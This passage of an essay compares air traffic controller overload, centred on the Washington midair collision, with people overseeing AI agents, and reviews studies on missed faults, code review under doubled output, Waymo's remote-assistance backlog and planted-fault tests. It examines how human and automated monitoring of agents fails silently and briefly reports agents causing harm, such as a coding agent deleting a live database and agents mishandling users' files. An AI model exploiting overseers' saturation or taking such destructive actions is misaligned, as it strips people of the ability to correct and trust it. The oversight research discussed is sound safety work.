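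The evidence best fits a mistaken expectation that high workload made harder to catch. The controller believed that the helicopter crew could see the jet, and that the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path. With five aircraft instead of 12, the instructor could still have picked out the wrong light, the same words could still have dropped out of the radio transmission, and the helicopter could still have been too high. A less busy controller would have been more likely to notice the problem, but might still have missed it. In a study that the NTSB cites, expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. The NTSB says only that a separate helicopter controller "might" have given the crew a better and earlier advisory.

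The 85 very close passes make it more plausible that the collision could have happened with less busy controllers, but they don't establish it, because the totals don't show how busy the controllers were during each pass.

### What one evening can't prove

Investigators examined this evening because it ended in a collision. Supervisors combined the positions so often that many evenings with the same arrangement must have ended safely, and this controller or others may have handled 12 aircraft that way many times without incident. The case therefore can't show that 12 aircraft was beyond this controller's limit, or that feeling a little overwhelmed is a reliable sign of danger. Hindsight may also have changed how he remembered the feeling.

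The records of close passes could support a better test. Researchers could use radar and radio recordings to compare how many aircraft the controller was handling during each close pass and during ordinary helicopter flights along the same route. If very close passes were much more common per flight when one controller had ten or more aircraft, that would be evidence that workload mattered. If they were about as common with five, the route and the reliance on visual separation would explain most of the risk.

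### The official response

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025. According to the FAA's *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*, the agency also temporarily ended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes there in February 2025 and increased the tower's staffing and oversight in April. It cut good-weather arrivals on runway 1 from 36 an hour to 30. The approach facility that feeds the airport had asked for a cut to 32 in 2023, but the tower's operations manager said district management had called the request "too political".

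The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. Several address the failure to split the positions. They call for limits on how long supervisors work without relief, a tool to help supervisors assess risk, and a rule that supervisors log why they combine another position with the one for takeoffs and landings. The NTSB also asked for conflict alerts that reflect how serious a conflict is, and for training on when workload should affect the use of visual separation.

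Progress on the NTSB's recommendations has been slow. In May 2026 the FAA told The Air Current that it had fully addressed six of them and planned to address more than half by the end of the year. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Tammy Duckworth said the NTSB had signed off on only two actions (AIN, 2026). In July the NTSB was still urging the House and Senate to reconcile their competing safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). It had objected that the House version did not carry out its recommendation on supervisors' hours.

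In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic and can sound an alert in the cockpit. Ryan (2026, *NTSB*) reports that the FAA has not said whether it will require the equipment, though it is reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities and has finished reviews in four others. In the NTSB's simulations, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The controller's alert came 26 seconds before impact, and the controller, who was busy, still had to pass the warning on.

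## What happens to people's checking when AI agents produce more than they can review?

An aircraft keeps moving whether or not a controller is watching it, so the effects of neglect soon show. A person overseeing AI agents can usually approve their work with a click, and a fault in that work may do no harm for months. An overloaded overseer could therefore keep up with almost any amount of work by checking each item less closely. To find out whether overseers do this, researchers would have to measure both how much work people review and what share of the faults they catch.

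### Checking one agent without a backlog

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what share of faults people caught when they were not overloaded. They gave 36 people an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and visibly broken in another. In the third, it contained a planted fault that the supplied tests did not detect.

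The code had to pass those tests before participants could hand it over, but the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent until they decided they were finished.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task, but their confidence barely varied. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

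Most of them had not simply accepted the code. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent's code contained a hidden fault | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

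(Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted check of this kind.)

In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants instead spent their time on checks like rerunning the supplied example, which would not reveal it.

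Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Fixing a fault takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the fault (62%, against 43% when they missed it), perhaps because they were reading. A manager who judged diligence by keystrokes could easily mistake less careful work for more careful work.

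Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements were unreliable. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were, but only when the researchers compared each answer with the same person's other answers.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visibly broken program, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the two. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, people overseeing reliable agents may check less carefully, because most of the work they see is correct and visible failures are rare.

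In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in how people check agents that operate a computer. People who read a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects.

The 39% figure depends on the faults the researchers chose and on who took part. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more when the stakes were high. But every participant oversaw a single agent with no backlog, so an overseer at work who misses a fault may not be overloaded. A study of overload therefore has to measure how often the same person misses faults when there is little to do.

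### Choosing what to check

Developers who use agents every day don't try to check everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Few watched their agents at work. Most reviewed the finished code, and how closely depended on what the code was for. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. This seems a sensible use of limited attention, since a fault in a prototype does little harm.

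Many developers also reduced how much they would have to check later by agreeing a plan with the agent or breaking the job into small pieces that they could test separately. Controllers similarly limit their later workload when they ask a neighbouring sector to hold back arrivals.

Other shortcuts reduced the checking itself. Some developers judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers who relied on the supplied tests in this way would have missed every hidden fault in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because the faulty code passed those tests.

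Finding a fault also creates more work, which may discourage people from looking. When an agent corrects its code, it may change other parts too, so the developer has to review everything again, much as a controller may have to repeat hurried instructions.

These interviews show which adaptations developers use, but not how many faults those adaptations let through or whether developers rely on them more as work piles up. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so beginners may manage their attention less well.

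### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer, and it reached that target about ten months later. Before a change becomes part of the product, a colleague normally reviews it and may comment, ask for corrections or simply approve it.

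| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

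The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The amount of commented review per person stayed level while the share of changes receiving it fell. This looks like a fixed capacity, as in the simulations of systems with a bottleneck. If overload had made reviewers slower, they would have commented on fewer changes in total. But a company-wide median could hide individual reviewers who did.

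The table's percentages, combined with the growth in volume, imply that the number of changes no person commented on roughly quadrupled. Some of this increase was deliberate, because the company moved much of its reviewing to AI tools and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically.

Overall delays gave a misleading picture of how reviewers were coping. In 2025 the slowest tenth of all changes came to take at least 66 hours from start to finish, but this figure then fell. For changes on which a person commented, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because more changes bypassed the slow queue. A manager who saw only that figure would have concluded that reviewers had caught up. Completion times in the waiting-line example similarly hid how little time each item was getting.

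#### What a steady revert rate can mean

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that they find has caused trouble. At this company, the share of changes that developers reverted fell slightly. One explanation is that checking held up. The AI tools may have caught faults that people used to catch, the agents' code may have had fewer faults to begin with, and reviewers who approved changes without comment may still have read them carefully.

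But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose a team used to produce 100 changes a month, 10 of them faulty. Reviewers caught 5 of the faults and users later noticed 2 of the rest, so developers reverted 2 changes. Now the team produces 200 changes a month, 20 of them faulty. Reviewers still catch 5, so 15 get through, and users notice 4 of those. Developers still revert 2% of changes, although three times as many faults get through and the number that go unnoticed has risen from 3 to 11. The revert rate stays the same here because people notice a smaller share of the faults that get through, which is plausible if fewer of them have read the code.

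The other measures are inconclusive. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, and they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults or old ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but their measures miss many defects and long-term problems.

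That seems right. A surge of faults that broke the product immediately would probably have raised the revert rate, because customers would notice them no matter how little anyone had reviewed. A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence against a surge of subtle faults like the ignored refunds.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from a vendor, Faros AI, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. If the last figure is a total, bugs per change fell by almost half. The bug figure can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the bugs.

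AI tools may not relieve reviewers as much as their wide use suggests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This comparison could hide a benefit, since people who are struggling have the most reason to adopt the tools.

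### Can oversight fail long before anything goes wrong?

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. They argue that saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests for approval, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

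When serious faults are rare, an overseer's checking can get much worse long before anyone notices a failure. Suppose an overseer approves 50 items a day and one item in 1,000 contains a serious fault, which is one fault every 20 working days on average. An overseer who catches 90% of these faults will miss one about every 200 working days. If saturation cuts the catch rate to 30%, the overseer will miss one about every 29 working days. If only one in five missed faults causes noticeable trouble, the first visible failure will take about 143 working days on average, or more than half a year, and until then the record will look much as it did before.

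The argument is sound if heavy loads do reduce the catch rate. Reid and colleagues present no measurements of this and rely on earlier research for the effects of trust and fatigue. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring a decline in scrutiny under load, but it counted comments rather than faults caught. Dissanayake and colleagues counted faults caught but did not vary the load. Together, these two studies make saturation plausible, but neither team observed it.

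The claim also shares a weakness with the extended-U model, because a clean record alone can't refute it. If saturation produces no visible failures for months, a clean record is compatible with both good oversight and none. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring the catch rate directly, for example with planted faults.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Developers who stop writing code, for instance, become less familiar with the code they have to review. This is a position paper that draws on earlier studies of automation and reports no new experiment. If the argument is right, checking would show a slow form of hysteresis. Reducing the number of agents would not immediately restore good checking, because people need much longer to regain a skill than to clear a backlog.

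The military evidence has a similar gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It identifies people's ability to supervise agents as an assumption behind established tests, but does not assess that ability, because doing so would take experiments on people, which the review did not cover.

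### More agents per person

The most direct test would give the same people one agent, then two, four and eight, and measure what share of the faults they caught each time. None of the studies of AI agents described so far did this, or anything like Homola's experiment at NASA, which raised traffic to three times the normal level. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because without such a test we can't tell whether a person with eight agents would catch slightly fewer faults than a person with four, or hardly any.

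*ParallelPilot* (2026) reports how many coding agents people ran at once, but the participants chose the number themselves. With a tool designed to help them keep track of the agents, they ran an average of 3.25, about one more than without it. They also got more work done in less time, and expected to be able to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents with the tool than without it.

Those expectations are weak evidence of where checking would break down. People choose a number of agents that feels manageable, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if an employer had given them twice as many. Comfort is also a poor guide to whether people catch faults, since most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident about the programs they had failed to fix.

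### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, many driverless cars in San Francisco needed human attention at about the same time. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

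Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote workers rose well above normal and the workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A total of 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were due to traffic jams or other drivers rather than dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

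The period before 5 p.m. may have been less calm than Waymo's filing suggests. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars had begun "almost immediately". City staff were best placed to tell Waymo about its stalled cars, but they also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

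#### Was it overload?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed to another possible cause, noting that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks and raising the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Poor connections may have made things worse, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the outage, blames a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. The company later told the regulator much the same, and it had little reason to invent an explanation that admits its staff could not keep up. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

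We can't tell from the published figures how many requests it took to overload the staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. That figure dates from after the power cut and doesn't show how many people were working that evening.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If the crossings were spread evenly over the six hours before the service stopped, and each needed a 30-second confirmation, ten people could have handled them all. All 70 people would have been busy only if each confirmation took more than three and a half minutes. So the requests must have come in bunches or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer them.

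The requests probably came in bunches, because they had a common cause. The waiting-line formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so that when one car needs help, most others usually don't. But a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once. A company that set its staffing by the average number of requests on an ordinary day could have plenty of spare capacity on such a day and still fall far behind during a power cut.

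The backlog may also have made itself worse. According to a post at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Freeing one might then require moving another first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Unfinished work would then have made the remaining work harder to finish, as in Rudolph and Repenning's model, but through street congestion rather than operator stress. Nothing in Waymo's account shows that its staff became slower or more careless, and an ordinary queue would produce the same delays even if they did not.

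Waymo's overload was easy to see because the cars waited for an answer. Code reviewers, by contrast, can reduce their backlog by approving changes without comment, which also improves their company's figures for completed work. Waymo's remote workers may also have confirmed requests more hastily as the queue grew, but Waymo has published nothing about the quality of their answers.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and that they no longer suit a fleet of its current size. If most of them were unnecessary, asking for fewer frees people to handle the requests that matter. But if the cars are sometimes wrong about a dark intersection, people will now have fewer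 chances to catch the mistake.

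## Would overload in overseeing agents show before it did harm?

Nobody has yet pushed overseers of AI agents past their limits while counting the faults they catch, so any answer relies on evidence from other jobs. Overload might show early, as a gradual decline that somebody could notice in time. It might appear as a sudden, obvious collapse. Or it might not show at all, with overseers approving work as usual while missing more and more faults.

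### The best case for each

An early warning is plausible because software can log when each item arrived, how long the overseer looked at it, what they asked and what they decided, whereas a tower supervisor has to judge from a voice on a loudspeaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that such records changed over time for 400 people who regularly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. If changes like these come before a drop in the share of faults caught, a supervisor could have weeks of warning.

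A visible collapse is most likely when many requests arrive at once and the agents have to wait for answers, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen inside an AI company. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and after further automatic filtering people read about 50. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that each needed a person, clearing them at that rate would take almost two years. A queue that long would be hard to overlook, though it is a worst case, because flags from one incident probably share a cause and one careful reading might settle hundreds of them.

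Overload may do harm before it shows, because the number of faults reviewers find can mislead a manager, just as a steady revert rate can. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, separates the faults reviewers catch from the faults they miss. If a share p of V items is faulty and reviewers catch each fault with probability d, they catch Vpd faults and miss Vp(1 − d). For example, if 2% of 1,000 items are faulty and reviewers catch 90% of the faults, they find 18 and miss 2. If the volume then doubles and the catch rate drops to 40%, they find 16 and miss 24, and a manager who sees only the faults found would think quality had improved slightly.

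Naito also cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents. The patents they grant are less likely to be valid, but the applicants who receive them have no reason to complain.

Airport security offers closer evidence because airports measure how many threats their screeners miss. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them, a method called threat image projection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 22 screeners who could work at the X-ray screen for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. At low and average task load, their catch rate held steady through the session. At high task load, they worked faster and caught fewer threats as the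 session went on. An earlier airport study described in the paper found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

Without planted threats, nobody would have noticed the decline, because the bags kept moving. The decline was gradual and fairly small, though, and its cause is uncertain. The researchers measured task load by how many images each screener got through per minute, so a screener who hurried for another reason, such as boredom, would also count as having a high load.

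### How the two jobs differ

| Feature | Controller | Overseer of agents | What it favours for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon an error shows | Usually within minutes | Seconds to months | Silent failure |
| Refusing or delaying work | Can refuse some requests, but aircraft in the sector keep moving | Can often leave work waiting | Early warning from a growing backlog |
| A colleague watching | Often someone alongside or a supervisor in the room | Often nobody | Silent failure |
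| Requests arriving together | Partly predictable from flight plans | One outage or bad update can trigger hundreds | Visible collapse |
| Easiest way to cope | Give pilots worse service | Check each item less closely | Silent failure |

The first row exaggerates the difference. The Washington controller's mistaken belief that the helicopter crew could see the jet stayed hidden until seconds before the collision, and some agent errors are obvious at once. For example, Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database.

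An overseer can't always leave work waiting either, because delay matters when an agent is already doing damage. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

A nearby colleague may not step in, as neither the supervisor nor the assistant controller did in the Washington tower. Overseers who work alone could also have someone check their records later, but controllers can't rely on a later check when a conflict is two minutes away.

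Air traffic controllers can face a surge of requests just as overseers of agents can, for example when a thunderstorm makes every pilot in a sector ask for a new route. A controller who agrees to every request still has all the aircraft to handle. An overseer with 300 requests can clear them in a few minutes by approving them all, so a surge that should have caused a visible collapse can cause a failure that nobody notices.

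The last row matters most. Most of the controllers' adaptations make pilots wait or fly further, and pilots notice. Controllers do sometimes check less, as the Washington tower did when it left separation to pilots. An overseer who copes by skimming inconveniences nobody, so other people are less likely to notice the overload.

Silent failure therefore seems most likely in work such as code review, where approval takes one click and faults show up late. It is less likely where each request needs a careful answer and delays annoy people.

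### Agents can wait

A good objection is that software, unlike most aircraft in flight, can stop, so an overseer who falls behind could pause the agents and catch up. Agents could also sort their own requests and send a person only those that need judgement. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource and proposes rules for when an agent should stop and ask, based on weighing the burden of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

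An organisation could prevent silent failure by capping the amount of work it accepts for review and leaving the rest in a queue that everyone can see. Its staff can then argue openly about whether to hire more people, run fewer agents or accept the delay. Naito proposes such a cap for fields like patent examination and peer review. It would limit the total review load, estimated from countable features of each submission, because a patent application with fifty claims takes more work to check than one with three.

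Waiting for a human takes time, however, and people have ways to avoid it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its AI, Claude, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Any company in that position will be tempted to remove the wait, and individual users already do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything automatically, usually to escape hundreds of prompts per session. Because these are all reports of failures, they don't show how often that mode causes trouble, but they do show that users who can make an agent wait for approval don't always do so.

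Sorting requests by risk before a person reviews them helps if the sorting is good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. The model used 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to classify. When software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software let some of them pass without review. Turan notes that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. If real reviewers tire in anything like this way, sending them more requests can make the whole system less safe.

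How much sorting reduces the need for review depends on how well the agent can tell which of its own work is doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Sorting also doesn't catch faults the agent hasn't recognised, such as the ignored refunds that many people missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The requests left for the person will be the hard ones, so an overseer who could handle 30 mixed requests an hour may manage far fewer.

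### What each signal would miss

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long items have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often the overseer overrules an agent. An organisation already has most of this information, so monitoring it takes little effort. But each signal can stay normal during overload or change for a harmless reason.

A growing backlog shows that work is arriving faster than the overseer finishes it, but it would not reveal an overseer who keeps up by skimming. It can also raise a false alarm. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time people took to get to a change rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 in the later period, but some may have given agents' code the lowest priority rather than being overloaded.

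Shorter reviews and a rising share of approvals seem like better signs of skimming, but a supervisor who relied on either in the four-month airport trial would have relieved many screeners who were doing fine. Screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, whatever the task load, but their catch rate held up at low and average load.

Both signals also change when agents get better, because better code takes less time to check and deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at code written by people in the same projects. The share approved fell from about 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient about everything. But that doesn't show they had become careless about agents' code. All the agents received updates that year, and nobody measured whether their code had improved.

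Questions and comments are even harder to interpret. An overseer may ask fewer questions because they have no time or because there is less to ask about. Yu and colleagues found that comments dropped most among reviewers whose approvals rose most, which they took as a sign of falling effort. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong will approve more and comment less. An overseer who has lost track of what the agents are doing might even ask more questions.

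Overseers' self-ratings would not identify those who are unaware that they are missing things, like the confident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Only planted faults measure what matters, which is whether the overseer still catches mistakes. But they cover only the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

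### Ten planted faults a shift

Planted-fault tests are routine in some jobs. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airports use threat image projection, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They found no published equivalent for people who review agents' activity at leading AI companies, although researchers have tested automated monitors this way.

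The airport evidence suggests that such tests work, within limits. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. But they caught an average of 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images, probably because some planted images look artificial. Someone who catches 90% of planted faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

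Suppose an overseer of agents normally catches 90% of planted faults, but only 60% when overloaded. The organisation plants ten faults per shift and sounds an alarm if the overseer catches seven or fewer. If catching one fault doesn't affect the chance of catching another, the alarm sounds in 7% of normal shifts and 83% of overloaded ones.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
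| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |

The alarm detects large drops well but often misses moderate ones. If the share of faults caught falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many faults get through, yet the alarm would not go off in two out of three shifts.

False alarms may also outnumber real ones. If one shift in 20 is overloaded, 1,000 shifts will produce about 42 alarms from overloaded shifts and 67 from normal ones. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a supervisor to look more closely, but it would be unfair to put these alarms on someone's record.

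A more serious problem is that the alarm may sound too late. If the organisation counts the results at the end of the shift, the overseer has already approved a day's work. Even if the alarm sounds at the third miss instead, an overseer who was overloaded from the start has only a 32% chance of triggering it by the halfway point. If the overload covers only the last two of the ten planted faults, the alarm sounds in about 19% of shifts. The test can therefore reveal chronic overload in a team, but it would probably miss a bad half-hour like the one in the Washington tower.

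Planting more faults would help. With 50 planted, an alarm set to sound when the overseer catches 38 or fewer would sound in about 0.3% of normal cases and 99% of overloaded ones. But at ten per shift, reaching 50 takes a working week, and planting them all in one shift would add a good deal of work for someone who may already have too much. Airports typically plant threats in only 1–4% of bags. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to tell good screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability. It took up to 189 as screeners improved to an average catch rate above 90%, because nearly everyone was scoring near the top.

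The example may have the same problem, because an overloaded person may still catch planted faults that are easy enough for people to catch 90% of them normally. Harder faults might reveal overload sooner, but people would also miss more of them on an ordinary day, so the alarm would have to be set at a lower catch rate.

Planting faults can also change the performance it is meant to measure. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so planting extra ones may keep them alert, but the score then applies only while the planting continues. People also behave differently when they suspect a test. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted fault stays in the work after it is approved. Airports do this by having the screener look at the bag again without the planted image. With code, software would have to remove the fault before the change went into the product.

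### Rehearsing the limit

An organisation could test for an overseer's limit before any real work depended on it. It would first give the overseer past items containing planted faults, with no time limit, to see which faults they catch. It would then raise the number of items per hour in steps, much as NASA's researchers added aircraft until controllers lost the picture. The results might look like this invented example.

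| Items per hour | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| No time limit | 92% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 15 | 89% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 25 | 71% |
| 30 | 52% |

This overseer's limit is between 20 and 25 items an hour. The organisation should then lower the load again to see whether the catch rate recovers. It should also repeat the steps in a different order on another day, because tiredness by the last step will make the overseer's limit seem lower than it is.

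This takes a long time. Even with 50 planted faults at each step, a measured rate of 88% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If a person checks 20 items an hour and every tenth item has a planted fault, collecting 50 results takes 25 hours for each step. Pooling several people's results would be faster, but averages can hide the point at which each person fails. Planting faults more often would also be faster, but it would make the rehearsal less like the job.

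The working limit has to be lower than the one measured in a rehearsal, because limits vary between people and from day to day. In the four-month airport trial, differences between screeners and between their sessions accounted for far more of the variation in catch rates than task load, time of day and time at the screen combined. Suppose limits average 24 items an hour, with a standard deviation of 4 across people and days. A cap of 24 would be too high in half of all shifts, a cap of 20 in 16%, and a cap of 17 in 4%. The true limits are probably lower than the measured ones, because people may try harder in a rehearsal and a short one won't show what happens after an hour at high load.

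### Relief without asking

Once there is a limit, somebody has to act on it. Controllers' experience suggests that relying on overseers to ask for help when they need it, though the obvious approach, would work badly. Some controllers see asking as a sign of weakness, and the Washington controller was waiting for two more helicopters that never came.

The airport trial suggests the same. Buser and colleagues let the 22 screeners end a session whenever they felt tired or couldn't concentrate. In the 129 sessions they ended for these reasons, screeners did not stop significantly sooner when task load was high, even though that was when their catch rate fell. If anything, they tended to carry on longer. They may not have noticed the decline, or may not have wanted to leave while bags were coming quickly. Either way, letting them decide when to stop did not keep their catch rate from falling.

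If relief comes automatically at a set point, nobody has to notice or admit that an overseer is struggling. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each person. When someone's load exceeds it, the organisation would slow the work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers as well as training them to recognise fatigue.

An automatic rule can still set the wrong limit. European regulations make screeners leave the X-ray screen after 20 minutes, but *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) points out that this limit has no clear empirical basis. In the later trial, screeners who could work for up to an hour caught 85.5% of planted threats on average, and those who kept to roughly 20 minutes caught 85.7%. A limit based on time alone therefore relieves many people who don't need it, and may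 leave someone at a very busy screen for too long. A limit that also depended on load would fit the evidence better.

If overseers are relieved when their backlog reaches a set size, they can put off relief indefinitely by approving items faster, which is the behaviour relief is meant to prevent. The number of items arriving is a safer trigger, because checking less carefully doesn't change it. Handovers are also easier for overseers than for controllers. A controller handing over a busy sector has to brief a colleague while the aircraft keep moving, but most agents can stop for ten minutes while the new overseer reads what they have been doing.
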